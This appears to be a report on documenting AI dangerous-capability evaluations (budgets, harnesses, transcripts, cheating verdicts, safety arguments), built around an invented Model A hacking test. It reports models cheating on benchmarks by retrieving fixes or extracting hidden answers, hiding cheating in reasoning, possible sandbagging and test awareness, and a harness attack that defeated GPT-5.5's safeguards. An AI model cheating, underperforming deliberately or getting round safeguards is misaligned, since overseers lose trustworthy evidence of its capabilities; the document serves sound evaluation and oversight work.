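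Network access belongs in the record because an agent with internet access may be able to look up the answer. Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, audited runs on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems, and found that Anthropic's Opus 4.8 Max had retrieved the existing fix in 63% of its successes. When Cursor restricted internet access and sealed off the code's history, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. An entry such as "Internet access: yes" is too vague because it omits how access was controlled. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), for example, the agents reached the internet through a proxy that let the researchers control and log what they used.

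### How the budget changes the score

An evaluator has to limit the length of each run, and the limit can change the result considerably. In one AISI cyber-range test, raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget, according to OpenAI's guide for outside evaluators, *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026).

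Such a score is a lower bound because of the way evaluators count successes. McFadyen and colleagues define a curve for each run *i* of a pass-or-fail task:

Sᵢ(t) is 1 if the run has produced a correct answer within its first t tokens, and 0 otherwise.

The average of these curves is the success rate at budget t. It never falls as t grows, so the true success rate at the evaluator's limit is a lower bound on the rate at any larger budget. Luck can still push a score from a few runs above the true rate. A run that the evaluator stops at 100 million tokens counts as a failure, although it might have succeeded at 120 million. If the curve is still rising at the limit, the same model in the same harness would probably do better with more tokens. A flat curve doesn't prove that the model has reached its ceiling, because a better harness might raise the success rate.

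The gains from a larger token budget vary widely between fields. McFadyen and colleagues compared typical published budgets with much larger ones, using six models and ten runs per task. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points on average. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, rose about as much between 64,000 and 5 million tokens. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, a far larger budget made almost no difference. They also looked at AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, where all ten models tested were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens.

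A small token budget distorts dangerous-capability tests in cybersecurity more than most other tests. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported in March 2026 that about 8% of its tasks went unsolved with 10 million tokens but were solved with 50 million. Runs with the larger budget cost about $10 on average. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimated how long a cyber task, measured in human working time, the best models can complete 80% of the time. The estimate rose from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. AISI also found that newer models gain more from extra budget, so a limit that was generous for an older model may be too low for a newer one.

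But a larger budget isn't always more informative. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems on four benchmarks and found that they kept improving up to 100 million tokens, but at a declining rate. OpenAI warns that a budget larger than any plausible attacker would spend can overstate how likely a problem is. Both OpenAI and AISI suggest reporting the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeeded. If a model succeeds once in 20 attempts at $10 each, each success costs an attacker $200, which many could afford.

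The unit of a token budget also needs defining, because studies count tokens differently. Suppose a run sends the model 1 million tokens of new input and 8 million tokens of earlier text that the server has stored, and the model writes 500,000 tokens. McFadyen and colleagues count all input and output, which gives 9.5 million. *Agent in a Bottle* counts stored input at a tenth and output at double, which gives 2.8 million. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* counts only what the model writes, which gives 500,000. A successor who applied one study's "5-million-token budget" under another's counting rule would be running a different test.

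The word "attempt" is just as ambiguous. It can mean a fresh run, a new answer within the same run or a repeated request after a technical error. McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 999 answers in a run and usually counted the run as a success if any answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, being able to answer again raised scores by 25.2 points when the model received feedback on whether each answer was right, and by 9.3 points when it did not. Without feedback, counting only the first or last answer lowered scores on most benchmarks. The record should therefore include how many answers the model could give, what feedback it received and which answer counted.

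Evaluators might not fix the number of runs in advance. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces a tool that adds runs where results are uncertain and stops where they are precise or stable enough. A record of such a test needs to include the stopping rule as well as the number of runs.

### How the harness changes the score

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and a long attack on a network soon exceeds that limit. Some harnesses deal with this by compaction, which preserves the important facts from earlier in a session, usually by replacing the old text with a summary. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on its cyber ranges when the harness used compaction, so a harness without it would have understated what the model could do. A successor needs to know more than whether compaction was on, since a bad summary might omit a password that the model found an hour earlier. McFadyen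 and colleagues report that the software asks the model to write the summary itself when the running text passes 130,000 tokens.

A team should keep the harness code, with a version number. It should also record anything outside the code that affects the agent's behaviour, such as the tools and their versions, the rule for retrying failed commands and whether the agent can see how much budget remains. In *Agent in a Bottle*, agents could check their remaining time and tokens at any point. An agent that knows it is running out of either may take a shortcut it would otherwise avoid.

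### Three kinds of claim

Evaluators have to choose a harness that suits the claim they want to support. OpenAI distinguishes three kinds of claim, shown here with examples from the invented test of Model A.

| Claim | Example | Harness it needs | What to record in particular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Model A can capture the flag in 25% of attempts | The strongest credible set-up, with the tools and budget that a capable user would have | The work done to improve performance, the budget, and why the set-up is a fair stand-in for real use |
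| Comparison | Model B is better at this than Model A | The same harness for both models, or the same small set of harnesses chosen in advance, with identical tasks, scoring and budget | Everything held constant, and any known way in which it favours one model |
| Safeguards | Model A's safeguards stop a skilled attacker from using it for this | The strongest credible attack by the kind of attacker in question | The exact safeguards, the attack method, and the effort allowed |

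The right harness depends on the claim it is meant to support. A harness tuned to Model A suits a claim about what Model A can do, but not a comparison with Model B. Using the same plain harness for both models makes the comparison fair, but may understate what either can do. When METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, changed its software, it reran models on the new system to keep its comparisons fair.

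In a safeguard test, the harness is part of the attack. AISI's experts used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a harness for their attack on GPT-5.5. The harness inserted a reusable pattern that defeated the safeguards, and kept that pattern in place across turns. If AISI had tested only hand-typed prompts, its results would have supported a narrower claim about resistance to simpler attacks.

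OpenAI suggests an open-source harness such as its Codex CLI for comparing coding agents, and asks evaluators to run at least a baseline through Codex when they test its models' capabilities. That is a sensible minimum for OpenAI's models, since many users will work with them through Codex. But OpenAI develops Codex alongside its models, so the harness may suit them better than it suits competitors' models, and a comparison between companies should include at least one other harness. OpenAI leaves open how to choose a harness for testing whether a model tends to misbehave of its own accord.

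### A configuration record for Model A

The record below covers the ten runs in which Model A attacked the small office network. A fingerprint is a short code that a computer calculates from a file, and it changes if anything in the file changes. The team notes anything it could not find out.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Capability: how often Model A captures the flag in a single run |
| Model | Model A, snapshot of 18 September 2026, version with reduced refusals |
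| Provider and dates | Developer's own API, private test account; 12 and 13 October 2026; start and end time of each run in the log |
| Provider's hardware and number format | Unknown; the team asked on 9 October and the developer declined to say |
| System prompt | Version 7, full text attached |
| Sampling and reasoning | Temperature 0.7, no fixed seed; reasoning "high", at most 16,000 reasoning tokens per call |
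| Safeguards | Developer's input and output filters off; account monitoring on |
| Harness | Team's own agent, version 2.3; code and fingerprint attached; the model keeps a notes file; the model summarises old text at 130,000 tokens |
| Tools | Command line and network scanner, versions listed; no web browser |
| Network access | The three test machines only; no internet |
| Container images | One per machine; copies and fingerprints stored, with every software package they need |
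| Task version | Office network 1.2; a new flag for each run |
| Computing resources | Per machine: 2 processor cores and 4 GB of memory guaranteed; shutdown above 12 GB |
| Budget per run | 300 commands, 20 million tokens (all input and output, including reasoning) or 6 hours, whichever comes first; the model cannot see what remains |
| Attempts | Ten runs, a number fixed in advance; one flag submission per run |
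| Retries | Up to five for a failed API request; none for a failed command, whose error message goes back to the model |
| Elicitation | One week, on practice networks only; log of all prompts and settings tried attached |
| How the runs ended | Two valid successes, at commands 141 and 263; six valid failures, four at the 300-command limit and two when the model gave up; two runs dropped, reasons in the scoring file |
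| Cost | $10 per run on average; $40 per success over the eight valid runs |

A successor can use the entry on how the runs ended to work out the score for a smaller budget without new runs. With a limit of 150 commands, Model A would have succeeded in one of eight runs, or 12.5%, compared with 25% at 300. The model had no access to its remaining budget, so a tighter limit should not have changed its behavior before the cutoff.

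The same entry shows whether 300 commands were enough. McFadyen and colleagues measure how fast a score is still rising at the limit by dividing the gain over the last doubling of the budget by log₁₀ 2 (about 0.301), which gives the gain per tenfold increase. They call growth under 1 percentage point weak. Here, counting commands instead of tokens, growth is 12.5 ÷ 0.301, or about 42 points. That figure is very imprecise because it depends on a single late success, but four of the six failures also ended only because the model ran out of commands. The team should therefore report 25% as Model A's score with 300 commands in this harness, not as the most it can do.

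## Recording transcripts, scores and judgments

With the configuration record for Model A, a successor could repeat the ten runs but could not tell how the team got 25% from them. That figure depends on the team's decision to drop two runs. To check that decision, a successor needs the result and transcript of every run, the code or model that graded it, and a note of who changed any grade and why.

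### Why nobody can re-check a total

Suppose two models each attempt the same 100 tasks once. The first passes 60 and the second passes 50. Many different sets of results could produce those totals, including these two:

| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both models pass | 46 tasks | 30 tasks |
| Only the first passes | 14 | 30 |
| Only the second passes | 4 | 20 |
| Both fail | 36 | 20 |
| p-value, paired test | about 0.03 | about 0.2 |

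The p-values come from McNemar's test, which ignores the tasks on which the two models got the same result. If the models were equally good, each of the other tasks would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. In the first case there are 18 such tasks, and the chance that they split 14 to 4 or more unevenly is

p = 2 × [C(18,0) + C(18,1) + … + C(18,4)] ÷ 2¹⁸ = 2 × 4,048 ÷ 262,144 ≈ 0.03.

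In the first case, the first model is better by the usual cut-off of 0.05. In the second case, 50 coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 30 to 20 about one time in five, so the gap could easily be luck. A successor who had only the totals would have to treat the two models' results as unrelated. The standard test for unrelated results gives a p-value of about 0.16 in both cases, so the successor would miss the difference in the first.

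OpenAI uses the paired test to compare its own models on safety. Between GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant, the score for sexual content fell from 0.857 to 0.806, and OpenAI marked the change as statistically significant. The score for hate fell further, from 0.904 to 0.827, but OpenAI did not mark that change as significant. Readers can't check either result from the scores alone, because the test depends on how many prompts changed in each direction.

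The record should also list each run of a task separately. METR found that, among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A successor who re-ran five of those tasks could get almost any score, and would need the old results for the same five to interpret it.

### What a transcript should contain

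*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) brings together current practice at AISI, CAISI, METR and other groups. It describes a log as including the model's inputs and outputs, the responses from tools and machines, and details such as times, token counts and error codes.

The outputs a model receives from its tools can be as important to record as what the model writes. In AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful requests, error messages showed the model a file path containing the word "benchmark". The model could therefore tell it was being tested, and researchers noticed this only later.

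Old transcripts are useful because people keep finding new things to look for. CAISI found several kinds of cheating by searching logs that it had collected for other purposes, and had people confirm each successful case. Users of SWE-bench Verified discovered that agents could find information about later versions of the code in a project's history. According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, the benchmark's maintainers host logs of the runs on its leaderboard, so outsiders could measure how much the loophole had affected old scores. CAISI also learned from other evaluators' transcripts that they ran the same benchmark without internet access, which CAISI had been allowing.

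The evaluator's copy of a transcript may be the only one. When METR evaluates open models, it protects its private tasks by using only hosting companies that agree to retain no data. If METR deleted its transcripts of these evaluations, nobody else could supply them.

### How METR's estimate for GPT-5.4 fell by half

The result of METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 depended on judgments about individual runs. METR measures a model by its time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that it expects the model to complete half the time. The first estimate for GPT-5.4 was roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had achieved some of its successes by cheating. OpenAI reports that the estimate fell to about 6 hours once METR disallowed those successes.

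METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure behind such estimates. METR chooses and adjusts a harness on a small set of practice tasks, then runs each of the main tasks six times, for about 1,000 runs in all. METR uses an AI model and a keyword search to flag runs that look like cheating, and staff flag others by hand. Several people check the flagged runs and settle any changes to the scores. METR then fits an S-shaped curve that predicts the chance of success from the time a human expert needs, and finds the time at which that chance is 50%.

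To redo the judgment on GPT-5.4, a successor would need:

- all of the roughly 1,000 transcripts, because the flagging may have missed some cheating;
- the instructions for the flagging model, its version, the list of keywords and the runs that each method flagged;
- the definition of cheating, the task instructions as the model saw them, and the intended solution to each task;
- each reviewer's verdict and reasons, including the verdicts on runs that the reviewers cleared;
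- the score of every run before and after the review;
- the human time for each task, and the code that fits the curve.

METR publishes its raw data and analysis code, so an outsider can at least repeat the curve-fitting. METR corrected a mistake in that step in March 2026, and a successor with the stored results can make such a correction without rerunning the evaluations. A successor can also see from per-task data how little evidence an estimate may rest on. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post, counted only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most for the models of the time, so one or two extra successes could raise a model's time horizon considerably, and disallowing a few successes on long tasks can lower it just as easily.

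With a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the treatment of cheating mattered even more. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
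| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

A run in which the model cheated can be counted as a failure, counted as a success, or left out, and METR does not regard any of the resulting measurements as robust. Counting the run as a failure assumes that the model could not have done the task honestly, and counting it as a success assumes that it could. Leaving it out avoids both assumptions, but for GPT-5.6 Sol this left METR with no data on several of the long tasks it most needed. An evaluator should therefore publish the result under each treatment. A successor can calculate all three if the record contains a verdict for every run.

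Verdicts on cheating depend on how each evaluator defines it. METR counts exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies that the task disallows. CAISI counts any solution that violates the evaluator's intent, even if the instructions did not forbid it. Instructions also change over time. In one cyber test, CAISI used to restrict models to the information and files it gave them, but it now lets them download the target program's source code. A run that broke the old rule could be legitimate under the new one, so the record needs to include the exact wording in force at the time of the run.

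### The scoring file for Model A

For Model A, the team keeps a scoring file with an entry for each run. Runs that ended the same way share a row here.

| Run | Computer's score | What a reader found in the transcript | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Pass | Intended route; flag at command 141 | Pass |
| 8 | Pass | Intended route; flag at command 263 | Pass |
| 4 | Pass | Flag found in a leftover setup file; third machine never reached | Dropped |
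| 7 | Fail | Third machine had not started | Dropped |
| 1, 3, 6, 10 | Fail | Still working at the 300-command limit | Fail |
| 5, 9 | Fail | Gave up with commands left, writing that the network had no way in | Fail |

The successor can now try other rules, such as METR's standard method, which would count run 4 as a failure. If a real attacker could expect to find careless leftovers of this kind, run 4 might count as a success, and the score would be three in nine, or 33%.

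Runs 5 and 9 are harder to judge because Model A may have refused the task rather than failed it. Dubois and colleagues ran similar hacking tasks and found that some models abandoned a task by claiming that nobody could solve it, which they classed as an indirect refusal. If Model A was refusing, the team should run those attempts again with different prompts, or report two successes in six, which is also 33%. The best evidence is the model's last messages in the two transcripts. If the file had contained only "fail", a reader would not know that these runs might be refusals.

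As in an audit file, each entry also needs a date and names, including those of anyone outside the team who had a say in the decision. It should state whether the people who made the decision knew its effect on the total. Preferably, the engineer who left the setup file behind should not rule on run 4 alone. As an example of outside involvement, OpenAI had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but a successor could confirm this only by comparing the drafts.

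### What the GPT-5.5 score left out

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, checked whether OpenAI's GPT-5.5 would sandbag, or deliberately underperform. It gave the model reason to think high scores might lead OpenAI to block its release or remove some abilities. The model still answered 99.6% of the questions correctly, which seems reassuring.

Apollo also rated how clearly the model's reasoning showed that it thought it was being tested for alignment (behaving as its developers intend). According to OpenAI, 52% of the samples in this condition were rated moderate or higher, compared with 0% when the model had no incentive to score low. In some samples, the model identified the test as one for sandbagging or deception. The 99.6% figure would be the same whether GPT-5.5 answered honestly because it was not inclined to underperform or because it recognised the trap.

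A successor needs the prompts from both conditions, the reasoning in every sample, the scale for rating awareness, and each sample's rating next to its answer. The record should also state whether the evaluator saw the raw reasoning or only a summary. A later model may mention tests less often for reasons unrelated to honesty. Apollo warned, in remarks on GPT-5.6 Sol quoted by Forkast, that a lower rate could mean less awareness or only less visible awareness. The record should also include the reasoning effort setting with the rate, because GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned more often than its predecessor about how graders would score it when both used the same setting.

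METR (2025) built MALT, a set of 10,919 agent transcripts with labels for behaviour such as cheating and sandbagging, to test AI monitors. The monitors needed to see the agent's reasoning to detect sandbagging well, but seeing it made little difference for cheating, probably because cheating shows up in the code the agent writes. METR had prompted models to produce most of the sandbagging examples, which may be easier to spot than natural ones, and it warns that some sandbagging leaves no trace in a transcript. AISI found that every model it tested tried to cheat, often without mentioning it in the reasoning, and that models did not reliably admit it when asked. The record should therefore include all of the agent's actions, even where the reasoning shows no sign of cheating.

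### Recording validity checks

OpenAI lists five hazards that can distort a score and asks evaluators to look for them in every assessment. The last column below shows what a successor would need in order to check that work.

| Hazard | Usual effect on the score | A way to check | What to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating | Raises it | Compare each success with the intended solution | The definition, the rules in the prompt, and a verdict on every flagged run |
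| Refusal | Lowers it | Look for open refusals, changes of subject and early exits | The number of runs affected, and any later attempts with other prompts |
| Leaked answers | Raises it | See whether the model can give details of a task before solving it | The questions and replies, the sites the agent visited, and the date the task became public |
| Broken task | Usually lowers it | Run a known solution through the task | The solution and its output, the fault, and the runs it affected |
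| Deliberate underperformance | Lowers it | Compare runs with and without a reason to score low | Both sets of prompts and results, with the reasoning |

The record should also include checks that found nothing, along with the method used. "No cheating found" is stronger evidence if a person read every successful transcript than if someone only searched for the word "hack".

### Graders and how far to trust them

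The team should keep the program that scores Model A's flags, along with its version number. Other judgments, such as whether a run contains a refusal, need a person or another AI model. If a model does the grading, the record should contain its exact version and settings, its full instructions, any examples it received and its raw output for each transcript.

The record should also show how well the grader agrees with people, but a single percentage can mislead. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 runs contain cheating. METR's best monitors caught 80% to 90% of the bad runs in MALT when they wrongly flagged 5% of the good ones. At that false alarm rate, a monitor that catches 85% would find 17 of the 20 and flag 49 honest runs, so it would agree with the human verdict on 94.8% of runs. A monitor that never flags anything would agree on 98%. The successor needs the numbers of correct flags, false alarms,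 missed cases and correct passes. Only about a quarter of the first monitor's 66 flagged runs contain cheating, so people have to review them, and the record should include the runs they cleared.

Dubois and colleagues show how much a grader can change during development. They first tried to detect refusals by searching for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous", but models refused in too many different ways. They then wrote instructions for an AI grader with four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal. The grader's categories matched a researcher's labels on 99.0% of 400 samples. The reviewers then noticed that some models gave up by calling a task unsolvable, and widened the definition of indirect refusal to include these cases. A successor who used the earlier instructions would get different counts from the same transcripts.

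Their account also leaves the grading model unclear. They name GPT-5 as the grading model in one sentence and credit the results to Sonnet 4 in the next. A successor needs to know which model was used because, as they advise, evaluators have to validate the whole grader again whenever they change the model behind it.

The record should include the human labels so that they can be used again, which is why CAISI stores its reviewers' labels. It should show which labels the team used to improve the grader and which it held back for testing, because a grader will seem more accurate on the examples used to improve it. It should also show which labels a person checked. MALT includes 8,229 runs that METR presumed harmless without human review, and METR estimates that about 6% of those labels are wrong. Where the judgment is subjective, several people should grade each item without seeing the AI's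 grade. The team should keep each person's grade as well as the final one, because an average of 3 out of 5 could come from one person choosing 1 and another choosing 5.

### How many transcripts to read

People can rarely read everything. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* explains that it turned to AI reviewers because reading every transcript by hand was not feasible. If a team reads a random sample instead, simple arithmetic gives the chance of catching a problem. When a behaviour occurs in a fraction *p* of runs, a sample of *n* transcripts contains at least one case with probability

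1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a behaviour occurs in 10% of runs, a team that reads five randomly chosen transcripts has a 41% chance of seeing it. To have a 95% chance, the team must read 29 transcripts, or 149 if the behaviour occurs in only 2% of runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives GPT-5.4's cheating rate in AISI's cyber tests as 14.1%. If 14.1% of runs contain cheating, a random sample of five will miss it almost half the time.

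The formula works only if the reader recognises the behaviour on sight, which is hard in a transcript of several hundred commands. It also applies only to random samples. EU rules call for random samples of evaluation results, but evaluators often have good reasons to choose transcripts deliberately. Dubois and colleagues suggest reading successes that took suspiciously few steps, runs that ended near a limit, and cases in which a model solved a hard task but failed an easier one. Choosing transcripts this way finds more problems per hour of reading, but it cannot show how common they are. The record should list the randomly sampled and deliberately chosen transcripts separately and state how much of each transcript the reader read.

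### Studies with human participants

Some evaluations measure people as well as models. METR's time horizons depend on how long human experts take to complete tasks, so an error in the human times would shift the result for every model. METR hires professionals with about five years' relevant experience on average, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and asks them to work as fast as possible. It sets each task's length to the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, leaving out failed ones. If three people finish in 2, 4 and 8 hours, the task counts as ∛(2 × 4 × 8) = 4 hours long, even if a fourth person gave up after ten hours.

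A successor might want to count failed attempts, so the record should include each attempt, its length and its outcome. It should also mark the tasks that lack a reliable human time. METR relies on experts' estimates or times from quality checks for those tasks, and both are weaker evidence than a timed attempt.

Other studies test whether a model helps people do something dangerous by comparing volunteers with and without access to it. The record should contain the recruitment and screening criteria, how people were assigned to groups, and the help available to each group, including whether anyone in the comparison group used another AI model. It should also include each participant's result and conversations with the model, and how many people dropped out of each group and when. If the weakest volunteers quit one group but stay in the other, comparing the remaining volunteers will misstate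 the model's effect, and a successor can detect this only from the individual results.

These files contain personal information, so the team should replace names with codes and store the key separately. Before the study starts, the team should also check that the consent form allows sharing data with a successor. If participants agreed to share their data only with the first team, a successor may have no right to see it.

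### The case for releasing results item by item

The discussion so far has assumed a successor who has permission to see the record. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should go further and publish the result for each test question by default, where law and ethics allow. To show that this is practical, the paper presents OpenEval, a public collection of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 questions. Each entry stores the original question separately from the text the model received, and records the model's settings, its response, and the score, along with any grading model and marking guide.

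Data of this kind can expose bad questions. The researchers examined 567 questions from MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, with results from 66 models. On a good question, models that do well on the rest of the test should do better than weak ones. On some questions they did no better or even worse, which can mean that the question is ambiguous or the answer key is wrong. The researchers also examined 1,000 simple logic puzzles about which animal fears which. The puzzles fell into three groups according to which models solved them, and the groups largely matched the correct answer, such as "sheep" or "wolf". The scores therefore partly reflected which animals a model tended to name, as well as its skill at deduction.

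One objection to archiving model responses is the work it takes. Evaluators already have the responses, so they don't need to run the models again, but they do have to convert, check and upload the files, and somebody has to maintain the archive. A shared format reduces this work but doesn't guarantee precise records. For example, a sample record on the OpenEval website identifies the grading model only as "gpt-4o", a name that covers several dated versions.

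The more serious objection is leakage. Published questions and answers can end up in the training data of later models, which then score well from memory. According to the paper, developers can use published questions to filter their training data, and evaluators can hold some questions back, restrict access or publish after a delay. Only the filtering depends on developers' good faith. METR did something similar with MALT, publishing 7,179 of the 10,919 transcripts. The published transcripts all came from tasks that were already public. CAISI likewise suggests publishing transcripts for a representative subset of tasks and keeping the rest private.

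Leaking transcripts from dangerous-capability tests can spoil the benchmark, and the transcript of a successful attack may also contain working instructions for repeating it, so the case for open release is much weaker than for other tests. A successor evaluator bound by confidentiality still needs the whole set, because the transcripts too dangerous to publish are often the successes on which the safety decision depends.

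## Recording how results lead to a safety conclusion

A successor can use the configuration record and the scoring file to repeat Model A's runs and recalculate the 25%, but neither includes the team's reasons for judging the model to be below the developer's threshold. Evaluators make several decisions to get from a score to a statement such as "the risk is low", and two evaluators who agree about every run can still disagree about one of those decisions. They will find the disagreement much faster if the first team wrote down each decision separately.

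### From 25% to "below the threshold"

The reasoning usually starts from a threat model, an account of who could use the model to cause what harm, and how. Nobody can test the harm itself, so evaluators choose a proxy test to stand in for it. For Model A, the team's reasoning file might look like this:

| Step | The team's entry | What a successor might dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Someone with no hacking skill uses Model A to break into a small company; skilled criminals left out | Skilled criminals who use the model to attack more companies may be the bigger danger |
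| Capability threshold | Developer's policy of 1 September 2026, full text attached: stronger safeguards once the model can do this "reliably"; the team reads this as at least half of single attempts | A patient attacker needs only one success in ten |
| Proxy test | The three-machine network; easier than a real one because nobody defends it, harder because the model has no web access | Web access might help an attacker more than defenders would hinder one |
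| Margin for weak elicitation | 15 percentage points, for a better harness and a larger budget | Four of the six failures hit the command limit, so 15 points looks low |
| Assumptions | The model did not hold back; defenders notice the first failed attempt | Nobody asked a company's security staff about the second |
| Contrary evidence | Six successes in ten on a two-machine practice network | Many small firms' networks may be closer to that one |
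| Expert judgment | Before discussing it, two staff put the chance that Model A is over the threshold at 10% and 35%; the team agreed on "low" | A 35% chance is not low |

The threshold entry needs the developer's wording and its date because developers revise their thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. A successor who judged an old score by the new wording could mistake a policy change for an error by the predecessor.

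The safety conclusion depends on the margin as much as on the score. Adding a margin of 15 points to a score of 25% gives 40%, which is under the team's limit of 50%. A successor who thinks a margin of 30 points is more likely to be right would get 55% and reach the opposite conclusion from the same runs.

Chance makes the margin less safe than it looks. With a margin of 15 points, Model A's true success rate in the team's own set-up has to be below 35%. A model with a true rate of exactly 35% would succeed at most twice in eight runs with probability

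0.65⁸ + 8 × 0.35 × 0.65⁷ + 28 × 0.35² × 0.65⁶ ≈ 0.43.

A model right at the limit would therefore score this low more than 40% of the time. With 18 successes in 72 runs, also 25%, the probability would be only about 5%. The 64 extra runs would have cost $640 at $10 each. Eight runs cannot support the conclusion by themselves, so the team must also be relying on its experts, and the file should record that. It should also keep the experts' two separate estimates, because one was three and a half times the other and the agreed word "low" doesn't show this difference.

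### Stating the assumptions

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Declare and Justify* that evaluations always rest on assumptions and that regulators should make developers state and defend them. The main examples are the assumptions that the threat models cover the important dangers, that the proxy tests are good stand-ins, and that the evaluators drew out the model's full ability. They think that developers cannot yet justify many of these assumptions well, and that regulation should halt development if the justification is inadequate, just as it should if a test finds unacceptable danger.

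If Barnett and Thiergart are right about the state of the evidence, that rule might stop most work on advanced models, and it would give developers a strong reason to overstate their case. But a written list of assumptions helps a successor whether or not a regulator acts on it. Anthropic's August report has something close to such a list. It divides the argument about misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions) into eight numbered claims, so a reader can dispute one, such as the claim that the threat modelling is sufficient, without disputing the other seven.

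The list should also show which conclusion fails if an assumption turns out to be false. METR criticised an earlier Anthropic report for not making clear which evidence would have changed the conclusion if it had come out differently. Anthropic's later report on its model Claude Opus 4.6 listed the claims its assessment depended on. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) proposed adding the claim that no other major AI developer was using a Claude model at scale. Anthropic had argued there was little risk of Claude sabotaging research at other AI companies, and METR thought this argument would be much weaker if one of them used Claude heavily with poorer safeguards. Such an assumption can become false without any change to the model, so someone has to keep checking it.

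### Facts that only the developer knows

Some assumptions concern how the developer built the model, which an outside evaluator cannot test. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it gave the company a checklist of assertions that its own conclusion relied on, and OpenAI answered them. METR used a similar checklist that year to review Anthropic's first report on sabotage risk, the danger that a model acting on its own could contribute to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) prints all ten items, which include these in shortened form:

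| What the developer confirms | What goes wrong if it is false |
|---|---|
| Nobody trained or modified the model in a way that would silently reduce a relevant ability | A low score may understate the danger |
| The model has no surprising feature, such as notes shared between many copies, that METR doesn't know about | METR has judged a weaker system than the real one |
| The written reasoning that METR saw is unaltered, and nobody trained it to win approval | Innocent-looking reasoning is weak evidence that the model is harmless |
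| Nobody has seen the model deliberately underperform at any stage of training, and monitoring should have caught it | Test results may be misleading |
| METR's access was good enough to get close to the best performance seen inside the company | The margin for weak elicitation is too small |
| The company's researchers know of nothing else essential to the assessment | The conclusion may miss a danger that they know about |

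Several items cover only "known" reasons for concern, so a "yes" reflects only what the person answering knew. The record therefore needs to include that person's name, the date and what they looked at before answering.

To check the answers, METR asked Anthropic to explain each one briefly and to let its own employees read them. It also asked to interview employees who had not seen the answers. Anthropic invited volunteers through its internal chat system and allowed METR to contact them and other staff privately. By publication METR had conducted only one interview, which turned up no substantial inconsistencies but was a limited check on ten assertions.

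A follow-up question from METR achieved more, leading Anthropic to revise parts of its report. Anthropic had first answered that training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can make the reasoning a poorer guide to what the model is doing. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. It later published information on the subject in the system card (the technical document that accompanies a release) for another model, Claude Haiku 4.5. If METR had accepted the first answer, its review would have relied on a mistake that Anthropic had not noticed.

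METR could publish the questions but not Anthropic's answers. An evaluator who took over from METR would need both versions of the answer about training, along with whatever Anthropic found in between, and would have to get them from METR or Anthropic.

### A separate mark for each claim

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* as practice for reports that Anthropic's safety policy might later require. They concluded that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not fully negligible. Besides the full report, METR received a draft of an internal review by another Anthropic team, sample data from earlier alignment tests, and the evidence Anthropic had used to conclude that Opus 4 was below one of its capability thresholds. METR could also ask Apollo Research what it had seen when testing an early version of Opus 4.

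METR split Anthropic's argument into 16 claims and marked most of them on three points: whether Anthropic presented the evidence adequately, whether the reasoning supported the claim, and whether METR agreed. It also graded each objection as minor, significant or critical. A critical objection would have made METR reject the main conclusion, but it found none and agreed that the risk was low.

METR used nearly the same marking system for the Opus 4.6 report in 2026 and again agreed with the overall conclusion. But it had significant objections to the reasoning behind eight of the 15 claims, compared with three of 16 in the pilot. For one claim, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be capable of hiding misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests, METR marked its own view as "uncertain". A successor who had only the two overall verdicts would miss how much weaker the support had become.

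The marks do not show how an argument changed. An earlier draft of METR's pilot review listed 17 minor and six significant issues, and the published version listed nine minor and three significant ones. Anthropic had dealt with many of the objections by revising its report. But some of the 12 issues in the published version were new, so readers cannot tell from the totals how many of the original 23 Anthropic resolved. They would need a log of every objection, the reply to it and the reason METR kept or dropped it.

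### Evidence in private correspondence

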